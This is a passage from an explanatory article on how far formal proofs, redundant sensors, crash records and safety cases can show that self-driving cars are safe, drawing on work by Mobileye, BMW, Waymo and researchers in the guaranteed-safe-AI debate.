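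Suppose each subsystem has a safety-critical miss with probability at most *p* per hour, and each of the three pairs of subsystems misses together with probability at most *cp*². The combined system misses only if at least one pair does, so it misses with probability at most 3*cp*². Ghosts add at most another 3*cp*², which brings the bound to 6*cp*². Setting this bound equal to 10⁻⁹ gives the reliability each subsystem needs.

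| How errors coincide | Highest *p* per hour | Average hours between misses in one subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 |
| *c* = 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 775,000 |
| *c* = 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 million |
| Always (*c* = 1/*p*) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 billion |

The same limits apply to ghosts. The last figure is too high because the bound counts a failure of all three subsystems three times. The exact requirement is 2 billion hours, the same as for a single system without voting.

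The first row shows why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect to need on the order of 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹. To be 95 percent confident that a subsystem misses less than once in 77,000 hours, engineers need about 232,000 hours of data without a miss, which is still feasible to collect.

Calculating by the hour also leaves some margin, because two subsystems that err in the same hour usually do so at different moments, and the vote then corrects both errors. If errors last one second and occur independently from second to second, two subsystems that each err once in 77,000 hours will overlap only once in about 2 × 10¹³ hours. The first row allows them to overlap 3,600 times as often.

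### Measuring how often subsystems fail together

Even with this slack, any pair of subsystems can be allowed to miss together only about once in 6 × 10⁹ hours. Engineers can't confirm such a rate by waiting for joint failures. If they drove ten million hours without seeing one, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that a pair misses together less than once in 3.3 million hours. For subsystems that each miss once in 77,000 hours, *c* could still be as high as about 1,800.

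*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reaches the same conclusion using the correlation *ρ* between subsystems' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When two subsystems each fail with a small probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about *ρp* + *p*². Redundancy brings its full benefit only if *ρ* is about as small as *p*. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so showing that *ρ* is below *p* takes a few times 1/*p*² observations. Because *p*² is roughly the failure rate that engineers want to prove for the whole system, proving that the subsystems are independent enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

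Even a correlation of 0.01, negligible for most purposes, removes most of the benefit of redundancy. With three subsystems and the 10⁻⁹ target, each would have to go 60 million hours between misses, compared with 77,000 without it. Gottschalk and colleagues' own calculation, for fatal accidents in Germany, shows that a direct test of a camera system would need 1.5 trillion labelled images on their most favourable assumptions. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

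They also measured correlations in small experiments, in which pairs of neural networks learned to recognise handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.73 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. Their errors nearly always coincided on the images about which both networks were most confident. In another experiment, networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions to imitate different sensors. This reduced the correlation further, but testing would still require more data than with independent subsystems.

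Gottschalk and colleagues warn that these findings don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from each other much more than two views of a digit do. The networks also made far more errors than would be acceptable in a car. For letters, a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a *c* of only about 6, but *c* could not have been higher than 10 because the networks misread one letter in ten. A low *c* for common errors is therefore no evidence that *c* is low for rare ones.

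### The physical case for independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption with physical reasons and give no measured value of *c*. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar both perform poorly in fog, heavy rain and snow, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect them to make different errors. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a ghost because its light bounces off particles in the air. A miss in one subsystem and a ghost in another do not count as a joint failure.

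The case for redundancy is weaker for lidar in fog. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that particles in the air can cause lost lidar returns as well as false ones. It estimates that haze reduces a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100, based on typical values for how strongly air weakens the beam. A lidar with a range of 100 metres in clear air would then detect objects only within 1 metre in dense fog. It could miss a stopped car at the same time as the camera, and the two would outvote a radar that had detected it.

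Sensors can share weaknesses in clear weather too. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that radar and lidar software sometimes has difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. The camera could also miss a stationary object such as a mattress on the road, because its detector may not have been trained on images of one.

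A shared weakness increases *c*. Suppose two subsystems make all their errors in the same 1 percent of driving, such as the hours spent in fog, and err independently of each other there. Each then errs in fog at 100 times its average rate, and the joint error rate over all driving is 100 times *p*², so *c* is 100. If the errors all occur in one hour out of 10,000, *c* is 10,000.

Engineers who know about the difficult condition can test for it specifically. In the fog example, each subsystem can miss at most once per 7,750 hours of fog, and about 23,000 hours of foggy driving without a miss would show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. But engineers must first identify the condition and still assume that the subsystems miss independently in that condition.

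Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect the car to slow down in fog, because subsystems with poor visibility can classify fast driving as dangerous. They argue that ghosts will therefore do little harm, since an emergency stop from low speed is not very dangerous. Slowing down would also help with late detections. With majority voting, however, the car slows down for fog only if at least two subsystems detect that their view is limited.

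Neither their paper nor the one by Werling and colleagues reports how often cameras, radar and lidar fail together in fog, rain or glare, or with unusual objects. Werling and colleagues say the dependence between sensor failures is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

### Test data from human drivers

The voting argument also needs a reliable estimate of each subsystem's error rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose measuring it offline by running the perception software on recorded drives, so that engineers can repeat the test after every major update. The recordings come from human drivers instead of the automated car. They concede that data from the car's own driving seems more suitable, but say that collecting it anew for each version would be impractical. They consider the effect of any reasonable planner on the sensor data minor and propose correcting for it by modifying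 the recordings.

At error rates this low, even a small effect could matter. An automated car may follow lorries at a different distance than human drivers do, or stop in different places, which changes what its sensors can see. With one of the calibration methods that Dixit and colleagues tested, changing a single planner setting made perception errors more frequent.

The paper makes a similar point against simulators. A simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one planner may still fail for a new planner that, with probability 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers. Perception is less vulnerable to this problem, because whether a mattress is visible doesn't depend on how other drivers react. But if the automated car gets into situations that human drivers avoid, an error rate measured on human driving may not apply there.

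### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye has developed the idea further since 2017. According to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company was building two completely separate self-driving systems. Mobileye now describes one perception subsystem as using only cameras and the other as using radar and lidar. It calls them independent, meaning that the probability that both miss a critical object is the product of each one's probability of missing it. That amounts to *c* = 1, and the company gives no measurement to support it.

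Putting radar and lidar in the same subsystem is sensible if both are weak at detecting stationary objects, because the cameras can then detect what both miss. Mobileye also uses different methods within each subsystem. For example, it detects vehicles by their appearance in a single camera and by triangulation between several cameras. Triangulation might reveal an object whose appearance the software doesn't recognise, but low sun could impair both methods.

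Two subsystems can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. If either can trigger braking, the car misses an obstacle only if both fail, but it also brakes when either detects an obstacle that isn't there. With three sensors, letting any one trigger braking triples the probability of unnecessary braking, according to a summary of a talk by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua (Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*).

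Majority voting also fails when there are more than two options. In an example from Mobileye, one system suggests turning left, another turning right and a third going straight. The company's solution combines a primary, a guardian and a fallback. The primary proposes an answer, such as where the lane is or which path to take, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer instead.

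The final answer can be wrong in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

The final answer is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If they fail independently, each with probability at most *ε*, the probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most 3*ε*². In slides for investors, Mobileye states this as an error of order *ε*², the same as for majority voting.

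The scheme depends on independence as much as the vote does, so the guardian can't rely on the primary's object list.

### Modelling shared causes

Werling and colleagues include shared causes in the calculation. BMW used their framework to develop and gain approval for Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without requiring the driver to watch the road.

In a simplified example of redundancy, three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them, respectively. With so few failures, dividing misses by encounters would give overconfident estimates, so the framework adds one to the misses and two to the encounters. The estimated miss rates are then 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently and at least two must detect a pedestrian for the car to brake, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

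If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, applying the same formula to the vote as a whole gives 1/1,002, about 90 times the earlier estimate. The earlier estimate is lower only because it assumes that the sensors' misses are independent.

A longer example, also with illustrative numbers, concerns a vehicle that sticks out into the car's lane. The car meets such a vehicle once in 50 hours on average and may fail to avoid it in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. Showing this by direct testing would take about two million staged encounters without a failure. The proposed design has separate camera, radar and lidar channels, each with a neural network trained on its own data. Each channel checks for a safe distance, and the car brakes hard when two channels signal that it should.

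Engineers stage 1,000 encounters to measure how often each channel fails to detect the vehicle and, when it succeeds, from what distance. They then build a Bayesian network, a probability model that shows which quantities influence which others. The network includes the connections between a single factor and the several channels it affects. It can also link perception to other parts of the car. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detection and weak braking tend to occur together.

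In the example, a simulation of 100,000 encounters predicts about ten times the injury limit for the entire system. The main cause is speed, because at higher speeds all three channels detect the vehicle later and the car needs more room to stop. The engineers consider reducing a filter delay in the sensor channels but need the delay to prevent false braking. Instead, they change the planner to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because congestion there pushes vehicles into the car's path.

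Such a model can include only the shared causes that engineers have identified. Werling and colleagues rely on different kinds of sensors and separate training data to justify treating the remaining failures as independent. In Gottschalk and colleagues' letter experiment, separate training data reduced the correlation, but most of it remained. BMW monitors its customers' cars for unexpected behaviour and reports that the system is operating within expected norms, but the paper gives no figures.

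### A simple detector with known limits

Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Synergistic Simplex, relies on its simple lidar algorithm being certain to find an obstacle that the learned system has missed, so it doesn't need the two to make independent errors. Bansal and colleagues use the geometry of the lidar to determine whether detection is certain.

The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest laser point, which it assumes is on the ground, and works upwards. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is level, but it rises steeply when it reaches an obstacle. If its angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues calculate how tall an object must be to cause this change at each distance. With the main lidar used in Waymo's public driving data, the algorithm detects anything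 at least half a metre tall within 75 metres. A mattress lying flat is lower than that, so its guaranteed detection range could be much shorter.

The speed limit follows from this range. If the car has a distance *D* in which to stop, can brake at *a*, and takes up to *L* seconds to react, the highest safe speed is

√((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In the simulated test car, *D* is about 21 metres for the back of a saloon car. With *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s, the limit is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). The two parts of the safety layer took up to 0.048 seconds in total, but using that value for *L* lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

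Bansal and colleagues tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs with a stopped vehicle ahead, varying the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stopped vehicle from the learned system's output. At speeds below the limit, these runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start, but above it, more of them ended in collisions.

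They also tested the lidar algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possibly missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but the total counts the same objects in many successive frames, so the test covered far fewer than 7,565 separate obstacles.

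The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps, which group points and filter out noise, could still discard a real obstacle. The guarantee also assumes that every laser beam that hits something solid returns a signal. Both the safety layer and a learned detector that relies on the same lidar could miss an obstacle whose surface absorbs the light.

Fog violates the same assumption. In haze that cuts the simulated lidar's range from 100 metres to 10, the formula lowers the speed limit to about 12 m/s (44 km/h), provided that the car detects the shorter range. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre, but the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres ahead. The algorithm would then have no ground point to start from, and the guarantee would not apply at any speed.

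## How much a planner proof says about the chance of a crash

The guarantee of Perception Simplex does not hold in dense fog, and every planner proof has conditions that may not be met on the road. A proof does not show how often its conditions fail or how often a failure ends in a crash, and engineers need both numbers to calculate a crash rate.

### Splitting the probability

Let *A* mean that all of a proof's assumptions hold throughout an hour of driving. The object list is right or within its stated error, the brakes are as strong as the model requires, and other road users keep to their assumed limits. Then

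P(crash) = P(*A*) × P(crash | *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(crash | not *A*),

where P(crash | *A*) is the probability of a crash in an hour when the assumptions hold.

The proof applies to only part of the first product, because it rules out only the kind of collision it covers. Other drivers can still hit a passively safe robot that has stopped, and a car that obeys RSS can still be in any collision that is someone else's fault. The table uses invented numbers for a million hours of driving.

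| | Hours | Collisions the proof covers | Other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 990,000 | 0 | 5 |
| An assumption fails at some point | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |

The car has 16 crashes, and the only figure that comes directly from the proof is the zero for covered collisions while every assumption holds. The proof also implies a limit on covered collisions, because they can happen only in hours when an assumption fails. Here that limit is one hour in 100, or 10,000 in a million, which is correct but too high to be useful. The actual figure of 10 in a million hours depends on how often a failed assumption leads to a crash, and engineers have to learn that from tests, simulations or crash records.

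The benefit of the proof depends on how many crashes the replaced planner would have caused. The proved planner prevents 200 crashes if it replaces an ordinary planner that would have caused 200 in the same 990,000 hours, but only one if years of testing had already reduced that number to one.

### If planning causes a quarter of crashes

Suppose an automated fleet has 100 crashes that better technology could have prevented, each with a single cause. Planning causes 25, perception 60, and hardware or vehicle control 15. These numbers are hypothetical, since public records don't give a reliable share for any of these causes. A perfect planner would prevent at most the 25 planning crashes, reducing the total by a quarter. Halving the perception crashes would prevent 30. No planner could reduce the total a thousandfold, to 0.1 crashes, because the 75 crashes with other causes would remain.

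Even the 25 may be too many, because a collision-avoidance proof doesn't cover some planning mistakes, such as illegally passing a school bus at a safe distance.

Crashes often have more than one cause, and removing any necessary cause prevents the crash. In the Tempe crash, perception kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and the planner then waited a second before acting. Even if such a crash is attributed to perception, a better planner could have prevented it or made it much less severe. Better planners could therefore help in more crashes than those attributed to planning.

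A planner also affects how much perception errors matter. With the RSS parameters of the earlier examples, a car needs 54.4 metres to stop for a stationary object at 20 m/s and 33.4 metres at 15 m/s. If the same detector first recognises a mattress 40 metres away in both cases, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one may hit it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). This benefit comes from driving slowly, which a proof about listed objects doesn't require.

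Strict rules can also cause crashes. A planner that must brake for every listed object will also brake for false detections, and some drivers behind it will be too close to stop in time. The same hypothetical fleet might then have the following results.

| Change | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 100 |
| Perfect planner, everything else unchanged | 75 |
| It also drives more slowly, which prevents 15 of the 60 perception crashes | 60 |
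| It also brakes for ghosts, which causes 10 new rear-end crashes | 70 |

With 45 new rear-end crashes instead of 10, the fleet would have more crashes than before, although many of them would probably be minor. Anyone estimating the benefit of a proved planner therefore has to test it with the perception system it will use.

### A model that varies both kinds of failure

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, try to do this calculation using some measured numbers. Two work at City St George's, University of London, and three at Intel. Their model car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They took the rates at which it changes state from recordings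 of human drivers on multi-lane roads with speeds of up to 80 km/h, and counted any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard.

When a hazard appears, perception either detects it immediately or misses it for a while. The average delay ranges from 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections to 2.9 seconds in slow driving at them. The driving policy (the planner and any safety monitor) then either responds correctly or fails. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious, and a slower one counts as minor. The researchers calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, just over a year of nonstop driving.

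| Chance of overlooking a hazard | Policy failure rate after timely detection | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | just over 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.8% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | 1% |

In the last two rows, accidents can also happen before the car detects a hazard, and the policy fails twice as often after a late detection as after a timely one.

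Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy. They say the worst results for policy failures and for perception failures differ by two orders of magnitude, but the figures they report differ by a factor of 12 for serious accidents and about 17 for minor ones. In ten further experiments, they varied the chance of overlooking a hazard from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and the policy's failure rate after late detection from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Neither made much difference to the results, which fell into two groups according to how often the policy failed when perception had worked.

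Taken at face value, this is a much better case for planner proofs than the hypothetical quarter. In the first study, if perception misses one hazard in 10,000 and the policy never fails after timely detection, the total accident probability is about 0.02 percent. A policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ raises it above 3 percent, so a perfect planner would prevent over 99 percent of accidents. The benefit is smaller in the last two rows of the table, where a tenfold better policy still leaves a third of the accidents. If the contributions of perception and policy add up, a perfect policy would leave about a quarter of the accidents in the third row.

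These results depend heavily on how rarely a late detection leads to an accident in the model. If the car meets ten hazards an hour, far fewer than the driving data suggest, it meets 91,000 in 9,100 hours and, at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, overlooks 91 of them. The first row of the table gives a total accident probability of about 0.22 percent, so about 1 in 41,000 overlooked hazards leads to an accident. That seems much too low for a car that has failed to notice the vehicle ahead braking, even if it notices a second or two later. The first study also assumes that perception eventually detects every hazard, which excludes cases such as a mattress that the detector never recognises.

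The two inputs are hard to compare because the perception figure is a probability per hazard and the policy figure is a rate over time. The difference between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ therefore means little. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the units differ, and say that some of the rates leading to an accident may be impossible to measure accurately. They varied those rates to see which ones matter. They intend the model mainly for designers deciding how reliable each part must be, and it is better suited to that than to predicting crashes. For example, the same chance of overlooking a hazard causes the most serious accidents in fast driving between intersections, so a company with a limited budget should improve detection there first.

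### What Mobileye claims for RSS

Because the crash rate depends on so many uncertain inputs, developers may want to prove as much as possible and test the rest. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, an Intel fact sheet from when Mobileye belonged to Intel, goes further and argues that because the model can be proved correct, testing is needed "only to ensure the implementation matches the specification" and doesn't require millions of miles of driving.

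Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that verification reduces the burden of testing by ruling out large classes of bad behaviour at design time. This is reasonable for the safety rules themselves. But an implementation could match the RSS specification perfectly and still receive a wrongly empty object list from perception, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues planned to validate perception separately.

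The proof doesn't shorten a road test of the whole car either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car crashes less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours of driving without a crash. The proof can save work later, when they change the planner. They can reuse much of their evidence about perception if the new version satisfies the same proved rules and doesn't make the car drive in ways that make perception worse.

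Mobileye also compared RSS with real crashes. In 2007, NHTSA sorted American light-vehicle crashes into 37 pre-crash scenarios, such as a car running a red light or drifting out of its lane, which covered 99.4 percent of such crashes in its 2004 data. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* goes through these scenarios to show that RSS assigns blame as people would.

In the four scenarios where the car in front accelerates, drives steadily, slows down or stops, a rear car that hits it is to blame for not responding properly. In a left turn across traffic, blame under RSS depends on whether the oncoming car had enough room to brake when the turning car pulled out. If it did, the oncoming car is to blame, despite its right of way. Otherwise, the turning car is to blame.

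The exercise involves no simulation and doesn't calculate how many of the crashes an RSS car would have avoided. It also leaves out scenarios with only one road user, including vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects. It therefore doesn't cover the mattress, and the 99.4 percent figure describes NHTSA's whole list rather than the part that Mobileye analysed.

The analysis assesses each driver using the vehicles' actual positions, and allows for limited visibility only where something blocks the view. In one example, a child running at 10 km/h comes out from behind a parked car and is visible only when the approaching car is less than 0.3 metres away along the road. To rule out a collision, the car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s, which Mobileye considers too defensive. Under RSS, the car is instead free of blame if its speed was reasonable, it didn't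 accelerate during its response time, it braked afterwards, and its average speed after the child came into view was lower than the child's.

RSS makes no such allowance when the software fails to list a car in plain view, so the RSS car is to blame for hitting it. In the same document, Mobileye writes that it believes cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents at a rate "1000x better" than human drivers. The scenarios support the claim that the rules for blame are sensible, but they provide no evidence for the factor of 1,000, which depends on how often perception is correct.

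### The argument over provable safety

Driving has become a test case in the debate over whether anyone can prove AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. A planner proof has the same three parts. In KeYmaera, the world model is the hybrid program, the specification is the no-collision formula, and the verifier is the theorem prover.

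*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a LessWrong post, argues that the approach is feasible for cars. It proposes starting with an operating-system kernel that has proofs like those of seL4, adding provable code that restricts the learned driving software to what RSS permits, and including ordinary reliability figures for the sensors. This would give a proven limit on the car's risk of causing an accident. The post treats the sensors as the easy part and says estimating engineering reliability is a solved problem, except for deliberate attacks.

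Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected to that part in the comments. He wrote that safety engineers know how to combine the failure rates of brakes and engines, but a perception system also has to detect when it is looking at something unfamiliar, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. He concluded that safety in an open world can't be proved. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author agreed and changed the title from *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*.

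Another commenter objected to the claim that cars obeying RSS would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, because the road might be slippery, the software might get the road layout wrong, or a pedestrian might ignore the rules. The author changed "have" to "cause" and argued that a safe driver is one who behaves responsibly, since nobody can prevent every collision. That is a fair defence of RSS, whose guarantee is about blame. But a car can also cause an accident by misjudging its grip on ice, so the corrected sentence still overstates the role of sensor errors.

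A third commenter doubted that the provable code around the driving software could work, because it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or permit actions that nobody had proved safe. The author answered that following the rules mostly means limiting speed and checking simple distances before changing lanes. The author seems to have the stronger argument here, because the ModelPlex monitors and the verified cruise-control model are working examples of such a restriction. The weak step is the one Dietterich identified. A reliability figure for a camera's electronics doesn't account for the mattress that a working camera films but the detector ignores, and the evidence on redundant sensors shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of such a miss.

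Andrew Dickson objects more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about systems of symbols and the world is not one. He uses self-driving cars as a test case because they rely on machine learning, lives depend on them, and companies have spent heavily on them, yet none comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. He compares them with the Perseverance rover. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the rover's landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. One analysis he cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Perfect software would leave the other 80 percent, just as the perfect planner in the hypothetical fleet left 75 crashes out of 100.

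*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that guarantees are about models, but argues that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. The model must include everything that could really happen, and it may include much more. For example, a claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. The passive-safety model works this way, allowing for worst-case behavior that real pedestrians rarely show. The paper also recommends ModelPlex-style runtime monitors.

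Such a broad model, like a perception contract, works well for measurement errors. To apply it to missed objects, engineers would first have to show that perception misses nothing within some distance, and Dickson says no proof can establish that kind of claim about the world.

The two sides also disagree about what the proposal would guarantee. Dickson says its advocates hope for guaranteed failure rates of 0 percent. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may allow some probability of harm. This makes the proposal more realistic, but for cars the guarantee can then only be as good as the probabilities used in it. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether anybody can measure those probabilities well enough. Dixit and colleagues have come fairly close for a slow robot in a room with chairs, but nobody has published such a measurement for a car on a motorway.

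### What engineers get from a proof

A proof can be valuable even if it doesn't give a crash rate, because it removes design errors that a test fleet might take years to encounter. Prebet and colleagues found such errors in trained networks, and Koopman and colleagues found one in the RSS formula, without a collision on a real road.

It also turns "perception must be good" into requirements that a supplier can test. With the earlier parameters, a car travelling at 20 m/s must have every stationary obstacle in its lane on the list while the obstacle is still at least 54.4 metres away. If the distance reading may be up to 10 percent too long, the reading at that point must be at least 59.8 metres. A perception team can work towards these distances and tell the planning team the speed above which it can't meet them.

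A proof narrows the search for the cause of a crash, because a collision of the kind it covers means that at least one of its assumptions was false. One of those assumptions is that the car ran the verified software. Investigators can check each assumption against the car's log. In the Philadelphia crash, where the sensors detected the stationary car far too late, an investigator would start with perception. At Tempe, checking the recorded commands against the RSS rules would have pointed to the planner during the second in which it held back the brakes, regardless of any earlier perception errors. This method only works if the car saves its object list and another record, such as video, shows what was on the road.

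### What Waymo's crash record adds

Crash records cover both products in the formula because they count crashes whether or not the assumptions held. The largest published comparison for robotaxis comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 of these serious crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

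| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
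| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least and now make up nearly half of the roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. The table doesn't show which vehicle hit which, but in NHTSA's reports the automated vehicle was almost always in front. A better planner proof would do little to stop drivers from running into the back of a robotaxi, unless the robotaxi had braked for an object that wasn't there.

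The record is also good evidence about perception. A fleet that often failed to detect people or large obstacles could hardly have so few pedestrian and single-vehicle injuries. The record is weaker evidence about how well the cars detect small objects, because hitting a chain or a piece of debris usually injures nobody, so most of these collisions don't appear in the counts.

Waymo explains most of the comparison's limits. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and covers surface streets but not motorways. None of the cities has much snow. Waymo corrected the human figures for unreported injury crashes with a national estimate that may not fit each city. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The mileage pools many versions of the software, so it can't show how safe the newest one is. These limits seem unlikely to account for a reduction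 as large as 82 percent, but they make the figures a poor guide to driving on motorways or in snow.

Waymo's results, announced on 24 September 2026, didn't include a separate figure for deaths because its cars hadn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Testing the target of one fatal accident in 10⁹ hours would take even more driving. At 30 mph, 271 million miles take about 9 million hours. Driving that long without a fatal accident would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in 3 million hours, a bound more than 300 times the target. Driving records can show that a car is safer than human drivers, but they can't show that it meets the target set by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so any claim to meet it has to rest partly on arguments about how the car works.

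### Safety cases

Engineers present such arguments in a safety case, a structured document that breaks a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. It lists what the argument has to address, including perception, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a method of proof.

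A planner proof could fill one part of a safety case for a car like those in the earlier examples.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| With a correct object list, the planner's rules prevent the stated collisions | proof |
| The software in the car follows those rules | ModelPlex monitor, code verification, tests |
| Perception lists obstacles early and accurately enough | recorded drives with labelled objects, staged encounters |
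| When perception fails, few failures cause harm | simulation, incident reports |
| The car as a whole crashes rarely enough | miles driven and crashes |

A proof about the planner can settle only the first claim. The third is usually the hardest to support, so a reader should be wary of a safety case that gives it less space than the first.

Waymo describes its own process similarly. Before release, it judges whether software is ready using a safety case that aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and it later checks that judgement against crash data.

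Popov and colleagues point to Bayesian methods for combining the two kinds of evidence. As a simplified example, suppose that proofs and perception tests leave engineers 90 percent confident that their car causes a serious crash only once in a billion hours, and they think the rate is otherwise once in a million hours. If the fleet then drives 3 million hours without such a crash, their confidence should rise to about 99.4 percent. Engineers who began at 50 percent would reach only about 95 percent after the same driving. Strong evidence beforehand therefore reduces the driving needed to reach a given level of confidence. But a planner proof can justify high initial confidence only about planning, and if the engineers have overlooked a common perception failure, their initial 90 percent was too high. Starting with a small fleet and enlarging it gradually limits the harm from such a mistake.

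Under UL 4600, companies should also monitor *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the perception claim, a company could count how often an unobstructed stationary object first appears on the list less than 54.4 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. Most of these late detections will be harmless, perhaps because the object is in another lane or the car is about to turn off, so the company can gather thousands of them without waiting for a crash. The count will be too low, because the log has no entry for an object that the car never lists and does not hit. To find those objects, the company has to check the list another way, such as by running a slower, more powerful detector on the recorded sensor data or having a person watch the video.
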